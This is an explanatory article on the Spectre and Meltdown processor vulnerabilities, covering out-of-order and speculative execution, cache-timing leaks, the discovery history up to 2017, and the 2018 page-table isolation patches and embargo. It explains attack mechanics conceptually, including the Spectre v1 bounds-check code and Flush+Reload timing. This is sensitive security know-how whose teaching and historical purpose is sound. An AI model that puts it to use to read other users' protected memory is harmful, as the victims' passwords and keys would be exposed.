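# Spectre, Meltdown and other hardware faults discovered long after deployment

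## How processors guess ahead and how the guesses leak memory

Spectre and Meltdown are attacks that read a computer's protected memory by exploiting shortcuts its processor takes to save time. Researchers disclosed them in January 2018, after more than one team had found them independently. Both attacks work even against software with no bugs, because the weakness is in hardware techniques that nearly all fast processors use. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that billions of devices have vulnerable chips. On such a device, a program without special rights, in some cases a script on a web page, could read passwords and other data it had no permission to see.

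### The machinery

A program is a list of instructions, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory or jumping to another place in the list. The processor works through them in time with a clock, which completes three billion cycles a second on a three-gigahertz chip. Values in immediate use are held in registers, a small set of slots inside the processor. Everything else is held in main memory, which is large but much slower. The cache is a small, fast store between the two that keeps copies of recently used memory in blocks called cache lines, typically 64 bytes each. According to *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026), a read takes a few cycles if the cache can serve it and hundreds if it has to go to main memory. The hardware fills and empties the cache automatically, and the only effect visible to a program is that some reads finish sooner than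 others.

A processor that stood idle during every slow read would waste most of its capacity. One remedy is out-of-order execution, in which the processor starts any instruction whose inputs are ready, even if earlier ones are still waiting. The idea goes back to Robert Tomasulo's 1967 algorithm. *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) reports that Intel's Skylake chips can start four instructions per cycle and keep up to 224 in progress at once. To make instructions appear to run in order, the processor holds finished results in a queue and makes them official, or "retires" them, in program order.

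A processor executing out of order soon reaches a branch, where the program goes one way or another depending on a value that has not yet arrived. The processor guesses the direction using its branch predictor, a component that records how earlier branches turned out. It then saves a copy of its registers and runs ahead along the guessed path, which is called speculative execution. If the guess was right, the processor has already done hundreds of cycles of useful work. If it was wrong, the processor discards the results, restores the saved registers and takes the other path, losing little more time than if it had waited. Instructions that are run and then discarded are called transient instructions, and there can be hundreds of them. On one Intel laptop chip, Kocher and colleagues could put 188 simple instructions between an undecided branch and the code they wanted to run transiently, and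 the processor still reached that code before the branch was decided.

A computer also has to keep its programs out of one another's data. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, is responsible for this, and ordinary programs may not read its memory. The processor enforces that rule by running the kernel in kernel mode and everything else in user mode. It also translates every address a program uses into a physical location, using page tables that the kernel writes separately for each program. Each entry in these tables covers one page of memory, usually 4,096 bytes, and contains permission bits, one of which can block access to the page in user mode.

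Before the repairs of 2018, the common operating systems listed the kernel's pages in every program's tables, protected by that permission bit, because switching into the kernel is quicker when the address map stays the same. The kernel also needs access to every program's data. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) explains that Linux and Apple's OS X therefore mapped all physical memory into the kernel's part of the tables, and Windows mapped a large fraction of it. Only the permission bit kept any program from reading nearly everything in memory.

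Processors split complex instructions into simpler internal operations. Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues note in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) that this design lets the maker change how some instructions work after the chip has left the factory. Microcode updates and a few hidden configuration switches are the closest thing a sold processor has to a software patch. Hill and colleagues call this ability limited, and most of the circuitry stays as it was made.

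### Why discarded work leaves a trace

When a guess fails, the processor restores its registers and discards the results of the transient instructions before they reach memory, but it does not restore the cache. If a transient instruction read from an address, a copy of the line containing that address stays in the cache.

Designers knew this and thought it harmless, since the contents of the cache can affect how fast a program runs but not what it computes. They even thought it useful. In *SafeSpec*, Khasawneh, Evtyushkin and colleagues (2018) cite earlier work in which reads from failed guesses sped programs up by fetching data they soon needed anyway. They also cite runahead execution, a design that deliberately extended speculation to get more of this effect.

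But a program can measure speed. A side channel is a path by which secrets leak through physical effects such as timing, rather than through a program's output. The idea is old. Hill and colleagues describe a 1970s attack on the operating system TENEX, which compared a typed password with the stored one character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. An attacker could place a guess across the boundary between two memory pages, observe whether the comparison had reached the second page, and so find the password one letter at a time. An eight-letter password from a 26-letter alphabet would take at most 208 attempts to find this way, while blind guessing might take 209 billion.

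An attacker can use the cache to keep a trace of a value that the processor is about to discard. Suppose a transient instruction has read a secret byte whose value is 83. The attacker needs a second transient instruction that uses the byte as part of an address. A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker sets aside 256 locations in memory and clears them all from the cache. The locations are 4,096 bytes apart so that the hardware does not automatically fetch neighbouring ones. The second transient instruction then reads location number 83, which is 83 × 4,096 = 339,968 bytes from the start. The processor discards both instructions and no register holds the secret any more, but location 83 is still in the cache.

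The attacker next reads all 256 locations with permitted instructions and times each read. In *FLUSH+RELOAD*, the 2014 paper that named this technique, Yarom and Falkner timed 100,000 reads from the nearest level of the cache and 100,000 from main memory on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i5-3470. The cache reads took about 44 cycles, including measurement overhead. More than 98% of the main memory reads took between 270 and 290 cycles, and none took less than 200. Reads from the outermost cache level take 22 to 39 cycles longer than reads from the nearest, so Yarom and Falkner counted any read under 120 cycles as a cache hit. On that machine, 255 of the attacker's reads would take around 280 cycles or more, and the read of location 83 would take far less than 120. In ASCII, 83 is a capital S. All 256 reads together take about 71,000 cycles, or about 24 microseconds at three gigahertz.

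Lipp and colleagues ran almost exactly this test as a first demonstration, using the value 84. A deliberate error stopped their program just before it read from the table of 256 pages, so officially the read never happened. Yet page 84 was the only page that then loaded quickly.

### Spectre v1: a guess about a bounds check

What remains is to make a processor touch a secret transiently. In Spectre v1 the attacker gets the victim's own code to do it. Kocher and colleagues explain the attack with two lines that could stand in any careful program:

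```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

Here `x` is a number that comes from outside, perhaps from the attacker. The first line is a bounds check, which makes sure that `x` points to a place inside the list `array1` before the second line uses it. The second line fetches the entry at that place and uses it to look something up in another table. The code is correct, and when executed in order it never reads past the end of the list.

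The attacker first calls the function repeatedly with valid values of `x`, until the branch predictor predicts that the bounds check will succeed. The attacker then passes a value far outside the list, chosen so that `array1[x]` falls on a secret byte elsewhere in the victim's memory, while the length `array1_size` is missing from the cache. The processor cannot resolve the branch until the length arrives from main memory, so it guesses that the check will succeed. It reads the secret byte (83 in this example), multiplies it by 256 and reads `array2` at position 21,248. When the length arrives, the check fails and the processor undoes these steps, but the line at position 21,248 stays in the cache, where a timed read can detect it.

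Spectre v1 exploits the processor's guess about the direction of a branch to bypass checks made by software. Hardware permissions don't prevent the attack, because the victim program reads only memory it is allowed to read. Canella and colleagues compare it to the "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Web browsers were badly exposed because they run untrusted JavaScript inside their own process and rely on software checks to keep it from reading the rest of the process's memory. Kocher and colleagues wrote a script that read private memory from the Chrome process running it. Their demonstration in C, which was not tuned for speed, read about 10 kilobytes a second.

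They observed the flaw on every desktop and server processor they tried, including three Intel generations and AMD's Ryzen, and mounted Spectre attacks on Samsung and Qualcomm phone chips that use the Arm instruction set. Hill and colleagues add IBM to the list of makers. A hardware repair is hard because, as they also explain, the processor has no information about where a browser's internal boundaries are.

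### Spectre v2: a guess about a destination

An indirect jump can have more than two possible destinations because it takes the address from a register or from memory. A program might use one to call a function that depends on an object's type. If the address isn't available yet, the branch predictor guesses one from a table of recent jumps, and the processor starts executing instructions there.

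On the Intel chips that Kocher and colleagues examined, the predictor identified jumps by the low-order part of their addresses and did not appear to distinguish between programs. An attacker's program could therefore train the predictor with jumps in its own memory, and the processor would later apply the resulting prediction to the victim. This could make the victim transiently run a gadget, a piece of its existing code that leaks data when run this way with values the attacker chose. Gadgets are plentiful. Even a very simple Windows program loads several megabytes of shared library code, and the researchers found several usable gadgets in such code and picked one more or less at random. With it, one process read the memory of another that was computing a hash from a secret key.

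Spectre v2 abuses the processor's guess about the destination of an indirect jump, so the attacker no longer depends on finding a suitable bounds check in the right place. Kocher and colleagues showed the attack between two ordinary programs. They had not tested it against the kernel but expected it might work there. A year later, Hill and colleagues listed the boundary between user programs and the kernel among those the attack can cross, along with the boundaries between programs and between virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out side by side on one physical machine.

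The original experiments give less evidence about which chips were vulnerable to Spectre v2 than about which were vulnerable to Spectre v1. They ran mainly on Intel's Haswell, and some tests that failed there succeeded on the later Skylake. The chip makers' response is better evidence. Hill and colleagues describe new controls over indirect-branch prediction for processors from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM, which the makers would probably not have added to designs they thought safe. Compiler writers developed their own defense, the retpoline, which replaces the indirect jump with a return whose prediction is harmless.

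### Meltdown: a delay in enforcing a ban

In a Meltdown attack, a program reads an address in kernel memory that it isn't allowed to read, and the processor raises a fault. The attack needs no wrong prediction and no help from the victim's code. A vulnerable chip fetches the data while it checks the permission bit. If the check fails, the processor marks the instruction as faulty but doesn't act on the mark until the instruction retires. Until then, later instructions can use the forbidden byte, and one of them can use it to select one of the 256 cache lines. The fault then discards the results of these instructions but leaves the cache as it is. Lipp and colleagues describe this as a race between the leak and the fault, which the leak wins often enough for the attack to work.

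Meltdown breaks the boundary that the hardware itself enforces between user mode and the kernel. The kernel's part of the page tables covered most or all of physical memory, so the attack also exposed other programs' data. Lipp and colleagues recovered saved passwords from the Firefox browser and read across containers, the lightweight partitions that cheaper hosting companies use to separate customers. On a chip with a feature that suppresses the fault, they read up to 503 kilobytes a second with 0.02% of the bytes wrong. Without that feature, they reached 123 kilobytes a second. At the higher rate, an attacker could copy eight gigabytes of memory in under five hours. The quick repair was kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), which removes nearly all kernel memory from the address map used while an ordinary program runs.

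Lipp and colleagues list nine processors on which Meltdown worked, all from Intel. They did not get it to work on AMD or Arm chips, but could not rule out that faster code would succeed, because their demonstration with the value 84 showed that those chips also kept executing instructions after a fault. By 2019, Hill and colleagues counted some designs from Apple, Arm and IBM as vulnerable, so Kocher and colleagues' description of the flaw as specific to Intel was too narrow. According to Canella and colleagues, the attack fails on AMD chips because they pass on a dummy value after a forbidden read, so the transient instructions never receive the secret. The same researchers did find a related leak on AMD processors, through an instruction that checks array bounds.

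### Broken specifications and incomplete ones

One might expect a chip that hands out secrets to be in breach of its specification. For Spectre, at least, it is not.

The specification is the instruction set architecture, which defines what each instruction does to registers and memory. Hill and colleagues trace the convention behind it to IBM's System/360 of 1964, a family of machines that ran the same programs at different speeds, so correctness had to mean getting the right results, however long they took. This convention served the industry well because designers could add caches and predictors as they liked, and old software ran unchanged on new chips.

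Reineke states the modern version formally, writing the complete state of a processor as a pair (*a*, *m*), where *a* is the registers and memory that a program can see and *m* is everything else, including the cache and the branch predictor. A simple processor, one that finishes at most one instruction at a time, is correct if *a* changes only when an instruction retires, and then takes the value that the instruction set prescribes. The definition doesn't constrain *m* or the number of cycles. Reineke gives the example of a small processor that takes one cycle for a division if the divisor is 0 or 1, and 32 cycles otherwise. It is correct by this definition, but anyone who can time the division can tell whether a secret divisor was 0 or 1.

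A chip can go wrong in two ways. It can break its specification, as when a divider returns a wrong quotient. A test can catch this by comparing the answer with the right one, and the maker can add the fault to the chip's published list of acknowledged defects, called errata. A chip can also meet a specification that leaves out something its users depend on, and no test against the specification will find that fault. Spectre is of this second kind, because after an attack every register and every byte of memory holds what the instruction set requires.

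Lipp and colleagues hold that Meltdown, like Spectre, poses no security problem at the level of the specification, since the fault arrives and the program never officially receives the forbidden value. Hill (2019), in *Micro-architectural & Architectural Implications of Meltdown & Spectre*, likewise discusses both as leaks from a computer that is "completely correct" by the old definition. Canella and colleagues judge Meltdown more severely, as a failure of the processor to enforce its own protection boundaries. The two views are compatible, because Meltdown is formally a gap in the specification, as Spectre is, but it also defeats the purpose of the permission bit. A local change in the circuit, such as AMD's dummy value, is enough to stop Meltdown. Spectre arises from speculation itself, and Canella and colleagues expect a remedy to need combined changes in hardware and software.

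Programmers who handled secrets had noticed this gap and agreed on a rule to address it. *Granite* (2026) recounts that many cryptographic libraries limit which events may influence timing, so that secrets do not. The rule covers only the instructions that a program officially executes, so code that followed it could still leak secrets through transient instructions. Kocher and colleagues concluded in 2018 that instruction sets would have to state what a processor may and may not reveal. Reineke's account of October 2026 describes that guarantee as still missing, so a designer can add an optimisation that makes currently safe programs leak without violating the instruction set's specification.

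Every design that follows a specification with this kind of gap can inherit the fault, and every new optimisation can add another form of it. A latent failure class, as the term is used here, is a family of faults with one cause, present in many product generations before anyone recognises it. The leaks through transient instructions fit this definition, but a division error in a single model does not, however many units the maker has sold. Lipp and colleagues found that Meltdown worked on Intel designs going back to at least 2010. Three variants became public in January 2018, and by October Hill and colleagues could list twelve. Canella and colleagues then sorted the known attacks by cause, looked for missing entries in their classification, and found six more attacks.

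## The written record before discovery, 1995 to 2017

Intel began selling the Pentium Pro, its first processor with out-of-order execution, in November 1995. On 1 June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown security flaws, reported the two Spectre attacks to Intel, AMD and Arm. Research papers, processor manuals and the discoverers' later accounts cover the years in between. Researchers had published most parts of the attacks by the end of 2016, and several of those who came closest did not believe the attacks would work.

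### What the 1995 date rests on

On their website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, the discoverers wrote that Meltdown potentially affects "effectively every processor since 1995" from Intel, apart from Itanium and the Atom chips made before 2013. They had tested it successfully on generations released as early as 2011. Lipp and colleagues give 2010 as the earliest release date among the processors tested, and Cyberus Technology, a German company whose founders were among the discoverers, says it tried Sandy Bridge, Haswell and Broadwell. For the first 15 years, the claim is only an inference from design, based on the fact that Meltdown exploits out-of-order execution, which Intel's main processors had used since 1995.

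That inference is weaker for Meltdown than for Spectre v1. AMD's chips also execute out of order but resist Meltdown, so out-of-order execution alone does not show whether a 1995 chip was vulnerable.

Spectre v1 needs only a predicted branch, a read on the guessed path and a cache that keeps the result, and Intel described all three in its manuals. Horn (2018) quotes a passage about the P6 family, which began with the Pentium Pro. There Intel explains that data can enter the cache even though the program may never have read it in the normal order, and lists branch prediction among the causes. In another passage Intel mentions reads into the cache from the wrong path of a mispredicted branch. Horn warns that the manuals change over time, and the heading of the first passage also names the Pentium 4, which came out in 2000, so neither passage proves that Intel's engineers had written this down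 in 1995. The oldest Intel design on which Kocher and colleagues report testing Spectre was Ivy Bridge, from 2012, so the evidence for earlier processors again comes from their design.

### Early warnings about caches and timing

Security researchers of the early 1990s knew that caches could leak information. They worried mainly about covert channels, in which a program that holds a secret deliberately passes it to another program by a route the system does not control, and they studied these mostly for military computers. In May 1995, six months before the Pentium Pro went on sale, Sibert, Porras and Lindell (1995) analysed the security of Intel's processor families in *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture*. They warned that a program could tell cache hits from misses by timing its instructions, and cited John Wray's 1991 analysis of timing channels for the method. Their remedy was to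 flush the caches, which could make them considerably less efficient. They also objected that hardware protection received less scrutiny than software.

The warning spread beyond specialists in April 1996, when a subscriber posted the abstract to the Cypherpunks mailing list, in a thread called *Re: trusting the processor chip* (1996). But a covert channel works only if a program that already has the secret is written to send it. Nobody had yet shown how to make an ordinary program, or the processor itself, send the secret.

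In 1996 Paul Kocher, who later helped discover Spectre, showed that an attacker could learn a private key by timing calculations that use it, without the help of a program that deliberately leaks it. The attack timed each calculation as a whole, so it worked only on code that was using the key and whose speed depended on it.

From 2005, researchers used the cache to infer what other programs were computing. Intel's Pentium 4 could run two programs at once on one core, and the two shared a cache. Percival's *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit* (2005) showed that a program with few privileges could use this shared cache to monitor the other and, in many cases, steal encryption keys. In attacks published from 2007, the spying program monitored a shared branch predictor and inferred which way the victim's secret-dependent branches had gone. Yarom and Falkner's Flush+Reload made cache measurements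 precise enough to pick out a single cache line.

All these attacks observed what the victim's program was supposed to do, so following the cryptographers' rule that secrets must not affect a program's timing could stop them. None of them made the processor run code the program had not called for. Later attacks did, which extended the leak from badly written encryption software to almost any data in memory.

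### The kernel's location, but not its contents

The next line of work, on defeating kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR), came much closer to Meltdown. KASLR puts the kernel at a different memory address each time the computer starts, so that an attacker who has found a software bug does not know which address to attack. In 2013 Ralf Hund, Carsten Willems and Thorsten Holz defeated it by timing forbidden reads of kernel memory. According to Fogh's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), they noticed that the processor completes much of such a read before it raises the error. An ordinary program could therefore learn where the kernel was, but not what it contained.

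Several groups extended this work in 2016. Fogh and Gruss (2016) presented *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode and Break KASLR* at the Black Hat security conference in August. Their attack used prefetch instructions, which are meant to fetch data before a program needs it. It let an ordinary program locate a driver in kernel memory and find the physical address corresponding to a virtual address. Like the earlier attacks, it revealed only locations in memory, not the data stored there. Fogh and Gruss told the audience that their talk was about processor design, not software bugs.

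Dmitry Evtyushkin and two colleagues reached the same goal through the branch predictor, and Felix Wilhelm applied their method to hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines. These attacks used the predictor to learn about the victim. Horn took the basic idea for Spectre v2 from Wilhelm's work and reversed the direction, so that the attacker's jumps influenced the victim's. Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2016), who were studying covert channels, had meanwhile published a finding that was also part of the attack. They reported that recent Intel processors offered no effective way to clear the branch predictor's state, and so no good way to remove one program's training before the next program ran.

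Fogh says in retrospect that by the end of 2016 researchers had Meltdown "surrounded on all sides". They knew that the processor did more work on a forbidden read than it had to, that branch prediction leaked information, and that other parts of the chip's pipeline probably did too. He already knew about Meltdown when he chose his papers, and he concedes that other people would pick different ones. He also thinks most researchers did not expect to find a bug in the remaining gap in their knowledge.

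### Who found what, and when

Anders Fogh worked for the German security company G Data and did most of his processor research after hours. He and Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology shared a hotel room at Black Hat in 2016 and talked late into the night about reading the kernel's data. According to the Taipei Times (2018), which interviewed several of the discoverers, Gruss objected that the chip makers would have caught such a flaw in testing. Fogh raised the idea again in London that November with Michael Schwarz, also from Graz, who thought Intel could not have made such a big mistake.

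Around the turn of the year Fogh realised that speculative execution might supply the missing mechanism. In March 2017 he got a Spectre-style demonstration working on his laptop in the audience at a conference. He then visited Graz and proposed a joint project on reading kernel memory. His hosts had other work to finish, and both they and Fogh were very sceptical.

Fogh went on alone and published the outcome in *Negative Result* on 28 July 2017. He describes a program on an Intel Broadwell laptop chip that read a forbidden kernel address and used the value to choose a location in its own memory to load. To learn whether the second load happened, he timed a later read of that location. It took 71 cycles on average when the program contained the second load and 286 when it did not. The processor had therefore continued after the forbidden read and brought the location into the cache. Fogh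 then set the value at the kernel address to 4,096, which should have moved the second load to the next page, but the program still loaded the location that a value of zero would select. He reported that the attempt had failed and concluded that Intel's chips probably replace the forbidden value with zero.

Fogh's experiment missed Meltdown by one detail, the zero he read from the register. Lipp and colleagues later explained that the register appears to hold zero when the processor handles the fault quickly enough, so their attack tries again whenever it reads a zero. Horn offers another possible reason. Fogh had prepared the kernel data with a call to the kernel followed by a prefetch instruction, and Horn's own attack stopped working when he used that combination, though he did not know why. Fogh recognised that the rest of his result was alarming, because the processor kept computing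 across the boundary between program and kernel. He called this a Pandora's box, a name that also referred to his unfinished work on what became Spectre.

Horn had already found the flaw Fogh was looking for. The Taipei Times reported that Horn discovered both Spectre and Meltdown in April 2017, but his account differs. His report of 1 June did not mention Meltdown. He had discussed whether a program could read kernel memory directly and thought it unlikely. He later tested the idea and reported it before Fogh's post appeared. Fogh confirms that Horn reported it first and had not seen Fogh's work.

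For Spectre v1, Horn read kernel memory on an Intel Haswell server chip at about 2,000 bytes a second. He had not found suitable code in the kernel, so he supplied his own through a Linux facility that lets ordinary users load small, checked programs into the kernel. For Spectre v2, he read the host kernel's memory from inside a virtual machine, crossing the boundary that mattered most to cloud companies. This attack read about 1,500 bytes a second after 10 to 30 minutes of preparation.

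Kocher found Spectre independently of Project Zero. He left a full-time job at the chip company Rambus in 2017 and began studying how making processors faster weakens their security. He and his co-authors learned that Project Zero had also found the flaw only after they had reported their own results.

The last two discoveries followed clues from the first. The Graz team had written KAISER, the Linux patch that later became KPTI, to protect KASLR. In the second half of 2017 they noticed engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft working hard on it without always explaining why. Gruss told the Taipei Times that Amazon had measured a slowdown of about 400% in some operations and still wanted every Linux user to adopt the patch. The team reasoned that protecting KASLR could not justify such a slowdown, and concluded that a much worse attack must exist.

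In late November Thomas Prescher of Cyberus, a former Intel engineer, spent an evening with friends in Dresden discussing Fogh's post. He tried the idea at home that night and by two in the morning had evidence that it worked. The Graz team ran its own successful test on 3 December and told Intel the next day, at about the same time as Cyberus did. On 13 December Intel replied that Horn and others had already reported the problems.

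The discoverers' website credits three teams with finding Meltdown independently and two people with finding Spectre. No team had seen another's working Meltdown attack, but the teams knew some of one another's ideas. Prescher started from Fogh's post. The Graz researchers had heard Fogh present his proposal in person and had seen the response to Horn's report in the activity around their own patch. Lipp and colleagues later added Fogh and Horn to the Meltdown paper as coauthors.

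### What the public record leaves out

A publication shows that someone knew a thing by a certain date, but they may have known it earlier. Gruss (2017), in *KAISER - do not map kernel in user mode*, offered the patch to Linux developers on 4 May 2017 as a repair for KASLR, and Horn (2017) replied on the public mailing list the next day. If the newspaper's April date is right, at least for Spectre, Horn already knew of far more serious leaks when he replied, while the Graz team did not. The only public trace of Fogh's working demonstration in March is a video of someone else's talk, which shows him packing away his laptop. The chip makers also knew from June, but the public did not learn of it until the embargo ended in January 2018.

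The written record does not rule out that a chip designer, a criminal or an intelligence service understood the flaws years earlier. The discoverers said "We don't know" about whether anyone had used them, because the attacks leave no traces in ordinary log files. Interviews fill some of the gaps, but they took place after the event. Horn wrote down part of his work on branch predictors from memory because he had kept no detailed notes.

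### Explanations for the delay

The definition of correctness as meeting the specification best explains the chip makers' silence. Intel (2018) responded to the disclosure by pointing out that a processor can be vulnerable while working within its intended specification, and Arm likewise described speculation as working as intended. Gruss had trusted the makers' tests to find such a hole, but no test against that specification could have found it. The definition also influenced what outsiders tried. Fogh opened his 2017 post by remarking that most researchers would dismiss the idea of reading kernel memory because the page tables forbid it. He set out to check whether the circuits enforced this rule as strictly as the instruction set suggested.

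Kocher blames a division of labour in which processor designers looked at performance and not at security. Sibert, Porras and Lindell had made a similar complaint in 1995. Meltdown supports their view, because Cyberus traces it to the way virtual memory, the cache and speculative execution work together, with no fault in any one of them. Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown attackers always have the advantage* (2018) adds that a small team of engineers typically builds a single feature in a few months, so a flaw in how features interact can easily be nobody's responsibility. But the division of labour cannot fully explain why the flaws were found so late, because the Graz researchers knew both processors and attacks extremely well. They heard the right idea from Fogh several times and set it aside because they assumed that Intel must have checked.

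Another explanation is that the flaws mattered little until computers routinely ran strangers' code. Meltdown is no use to someone who can already read everything on a machine, but it could be very useful to a cloud customer or someone running a malicious web page. This helps explain the 1990s, when research on covert channels served mainly military systems. It is less convincing for the years after 2005, when Percival and others were attacking shared processors and rented servers were becoming common. People also shared computers long before the cloud, as the TENEX attack of the 1970s shows.

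Only some of the tools came late. Sibert, Porras and Lindell already knew how to detect a cache hit by timing. Researchers still lacked a precise and general method, which Flush+Reload supplied, and a detailed account of how the branch predictor worked, which Intel had only partly published. Horn built on Evtyushkin's 2016 measurements but still needed many experiments of his own to make Spectre v2 work. Meltdown took much less work. Prescher needed one night once he had learned from Fogh's post where to look, which weakens Hackaday's argument that the flaws took twenty years to exploit because exploiting them was hard.

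The first two explanations held throughout the period, so they can account for a long delay but not for its end in 2017. Tools and published measurements, however, changed most between 2013 and 2016, just before several people found the same flaws within a year. That timing supports Fogh's view that shared knowledge had led them all to the same discovery. By the discoverers' own accounts, disbelief delayed some of them for months. Fogh and the Graz team doubted the attack before they tried it, Horn left Meltdown out of his first report because he thought it unlikely, and when Prescher's own code worked, he first thought it could not be true.

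## The patch record: page-table isolation and the repairs of 2018

The Graz team's KAISER patch had been on the public Linux mailing list for four weeks when Horn reported Spectre to the chip makers on 1 June 2017. It was written to protect KASLR, but it also defended against Meltdown. Within seven months of Horn's report, it had become the main repair for Meltdown in Linux, under the name KPTI, and Microsoft and Apple had built their own versions. No such defence existed for Spectre, and its repairs went much worse.

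### Two sets of page tables

Gruss, Lipp and colleagues (2017), in *KASLR is Dead*, studied three published attacks that locate the kernel by timing. All three worked because every program's page tables included the kernel's pages. The time the processor took to reject a forbidden address differed slightly depending on whether a real page was there. The obvious remedy was to remove the kernel from the tables while an ordinary program runs. Two groups had proposed this in 2016, but one suspected it would be too slow to use.

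Adding the kernel's pages to a program's page tables whenever a thread entered the kernel would be slow. It would also make the pages appear for the program's other threads, which run at the same time on different cores and share the same tables. KAISER therefore gives each process two sets of tables. The full set lists the program's memory and the kernel's, and the processor uses it only in kernel mode. The shadow set lists the program's memory and a very small part of the kernel.

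A program enters the kernel when it makes a system call, which is a request for a service such as reading a file, or when a device interrupts it. The shadow tables are still active at that moment, so they must contain the code that handles the entry, the list of where to go for each kind of interrupt, and some working space. The entry code first switches to the full tables, and the last step on the way out is to switch back. The processor finds its current tables through a register called CR3. The Graz team put each pair of top-level tables side by side in memory, 4,096 bytes apart, so that the entry code can switch between them by changing one bit in CR3.

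The team then repeated the three attacks on a desktop computer with an Intel Skylake chip. In one of them, the attacker reads a forbidden address twice and times the second error. Without KAISER, the second error took 12,282 cycles on average if the kernel used the address and 12,307 if it did not. With KAISER, it took 14,621 cycles in both cases.

### Why this stops Meltdown but not Spectre

Meltdown requires a page-table entry that gives the physical location of the forbidden data. With KAISER, the processor finds no entry for the kernel address, so it has no location to fetch from. The program still gets a fault, but the transient instructions that run before it never receive the secret.

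Lipp and colleagues confirmed by experiment that KAISER stopped the leak, except from the few kernel pages that the shadow tables still list. Those pages hold no passwords or keys, but they may hold pointers, from which an attacker could calculate where the rest of the kernel is. KAISER therefore protects the kernel's contents better than its location, which it was designed to hide.

Page-table isolation does not stop Spectre. In Spectre v1, the victim's own code reads memory that it is allowed to read. If the victim is the kernel, the attacker makes a system call, and the entry code switches to the full page tables that the kernel needs to work. All of the kernel's memory is then mapped again by the time its code speculatively runs past a bounds check. If the victim is a browser and the attacker is a script inside it, both use the same tables throughout. Spectre v2 depends on what the branch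 predictor has stored, and changing the page tables does not erase that.

Gruss and colleagues at Graz had seen part of this limit. They left attacks through the branch predictor out of KAISER's scope, partly because nobody had yet worked out how the predictor behaved in recent Intel chips. They wrote that if someone did, attacks on systems with KAISER would be possible. They had in mind attacks that find the kernel's location, but Horn's experiments on the predictor that year led to an attack that reads kernel memory.

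### From prototype to KPTI

Switching tables is slow mainly because of the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recent address translations. Writing to CR3 normally empties it, and the processor then has to look up each address in the page tables again. Linux used to avoid this by keeping the same tables on entry to the kernel. It also marked the kernel's pages as "global", which kept their translations in the TLB even when the processor switched programs. Both practices had to end with KAISER, because a leftover translation of a kernel address would defeat the purpose of removing that address from the tables.

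Process-context identifiers (PCIDs) recover some of the lost speed. The processor tags each translation in the TLB with a PCID and uses the translation only if its tag matches the page tables now active. The full and shadow tables have different tags, so translations from both can stay in the TLB when the processor switches between them. Hansen (2017), in *[PATCH 00/23] KAISER*, timed a very short system call that changes the current position in a file. Linux completed 5.2 million calls a second without KAISER, 2.2 million with KAISER alone, and 3.0 million with KAISER and PCIDs. Most programs spend far less of their time on system calls, and Hansen thought a 5% slowdown was typical, while the Graz team had claimed 0.28%.

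Dave Hansen, an Intel engineer, posted these figures on 31 October with a heavily modified version of the Graz patch. He said the patch's purpose was to protect KASLR and did not mention that programs could read the kernel's data. The modifications were needed because the researchers had built their prototype to show that the idea worked, and had developed it mainly on virtual machines and one Skylake system. In *Kernel Isolation*, Gruss, Hansen and Gregg (2018) describe making it reliable as a cycle of finding a test that crashed the kernel, fixing the cause and moving on to the next test. Some interrupts, for example, can arrive at almost any moment, even after the kernel has switched back to the shadow tables but before it has returned to the program, so the code that handles them needs a special way to determine which tables to restore.

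The prototype's shadow tables also mapped every thread's kernel stack, the working memory where the kernel might have left secrets for Meltdown to expose. In KPTI, the developers replaced these with small entry stacks that hold much less data. Linux developers merged the work in stages during December 2017.

Microsoft's version, KVA Shadow, also uses PCIDs. It reuses the "global" mark for the program's own pages, so they stay in the TLB when the program enters the kernel. Microsoft designed it only to stop attacks like Meltdown and dropped the wider aim of protecting KASLR. Apple introduced its version, Double Map, in macOS 10.13.2. Apple's mobile devices have Arm-based chips, which use one register for the program's tables and another for the kernel's. On those chips, Apple changes the range of addresses that the kernel's register covers and needs no second copy of the tables.

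### The embargo and who was left out

The public learned of the flaws on 3 January 2018, 216 days after Horn's report. Thomas Gleixner, who maintains the part of Linux specific to Intel and AMD processors, puts the usual embargo for a software flaw in Linux at seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases (*Kernel hacking behind closed doors*, 2019). Hardware flaws take longer because they affect every operating system and some repairs need new microcode. MacRumors (2018) reports that Google gave Intel, AMD and Arm 90 days, which would have ended on 30 August. Google then extended the deadline to 3 January and later to 9 January, according to a Reuters report cited in techyes' *Intel meltdown spectre no us goverment warning*.

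Intel took charge of coordination. By Gleixner's account, Microsoft and Apple learned of the flaws in August and the Linux companies Red Hat and SUSE in September. Intel had a separate team for each Linux company and did not let them talk to one another. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, said that kernel developers heard nothing until 25 October, and then only rumours. In Linux Today's *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown Spectre Response*, he said that even those reached them because another large operating-system company had pressed Intel to tell them. LXer also quotes him as complaining that Intel never told Oracle. Gleixner and his fellow maintainers received a partial account of Meltdown in October. Intel told them about Spectre on 21 December, 13 days before the public learned of it.

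Smaller projects fared worse. Theo de Raadt, who leads the free operating system OpenBSD, called the process "selective disclosure" in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *OpenBSD's De Raadt Pans 'Incredibly Bad' Disclsoure of Intel CPU Bug*. He said only the largest companies had received advance information.

Governments mostly received no advance warning either. Intel told US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, on 3 January, after the press had published the story. It defended the delay by saying that hackers had not exploited the flaws. At a Senate hearing in July 2018, Senator John Thune said that only IBM had contacted the US government before the disclosure, MeriTalk reports. Intel had earlier warned certain customers, including some Chinese companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Intel warned Chinese tech firms of security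 flaws before telling U.S. government*. The lack of preparation showed in CERT's first advice, which was to replace affected processors. CERT then revised this to installing patches.

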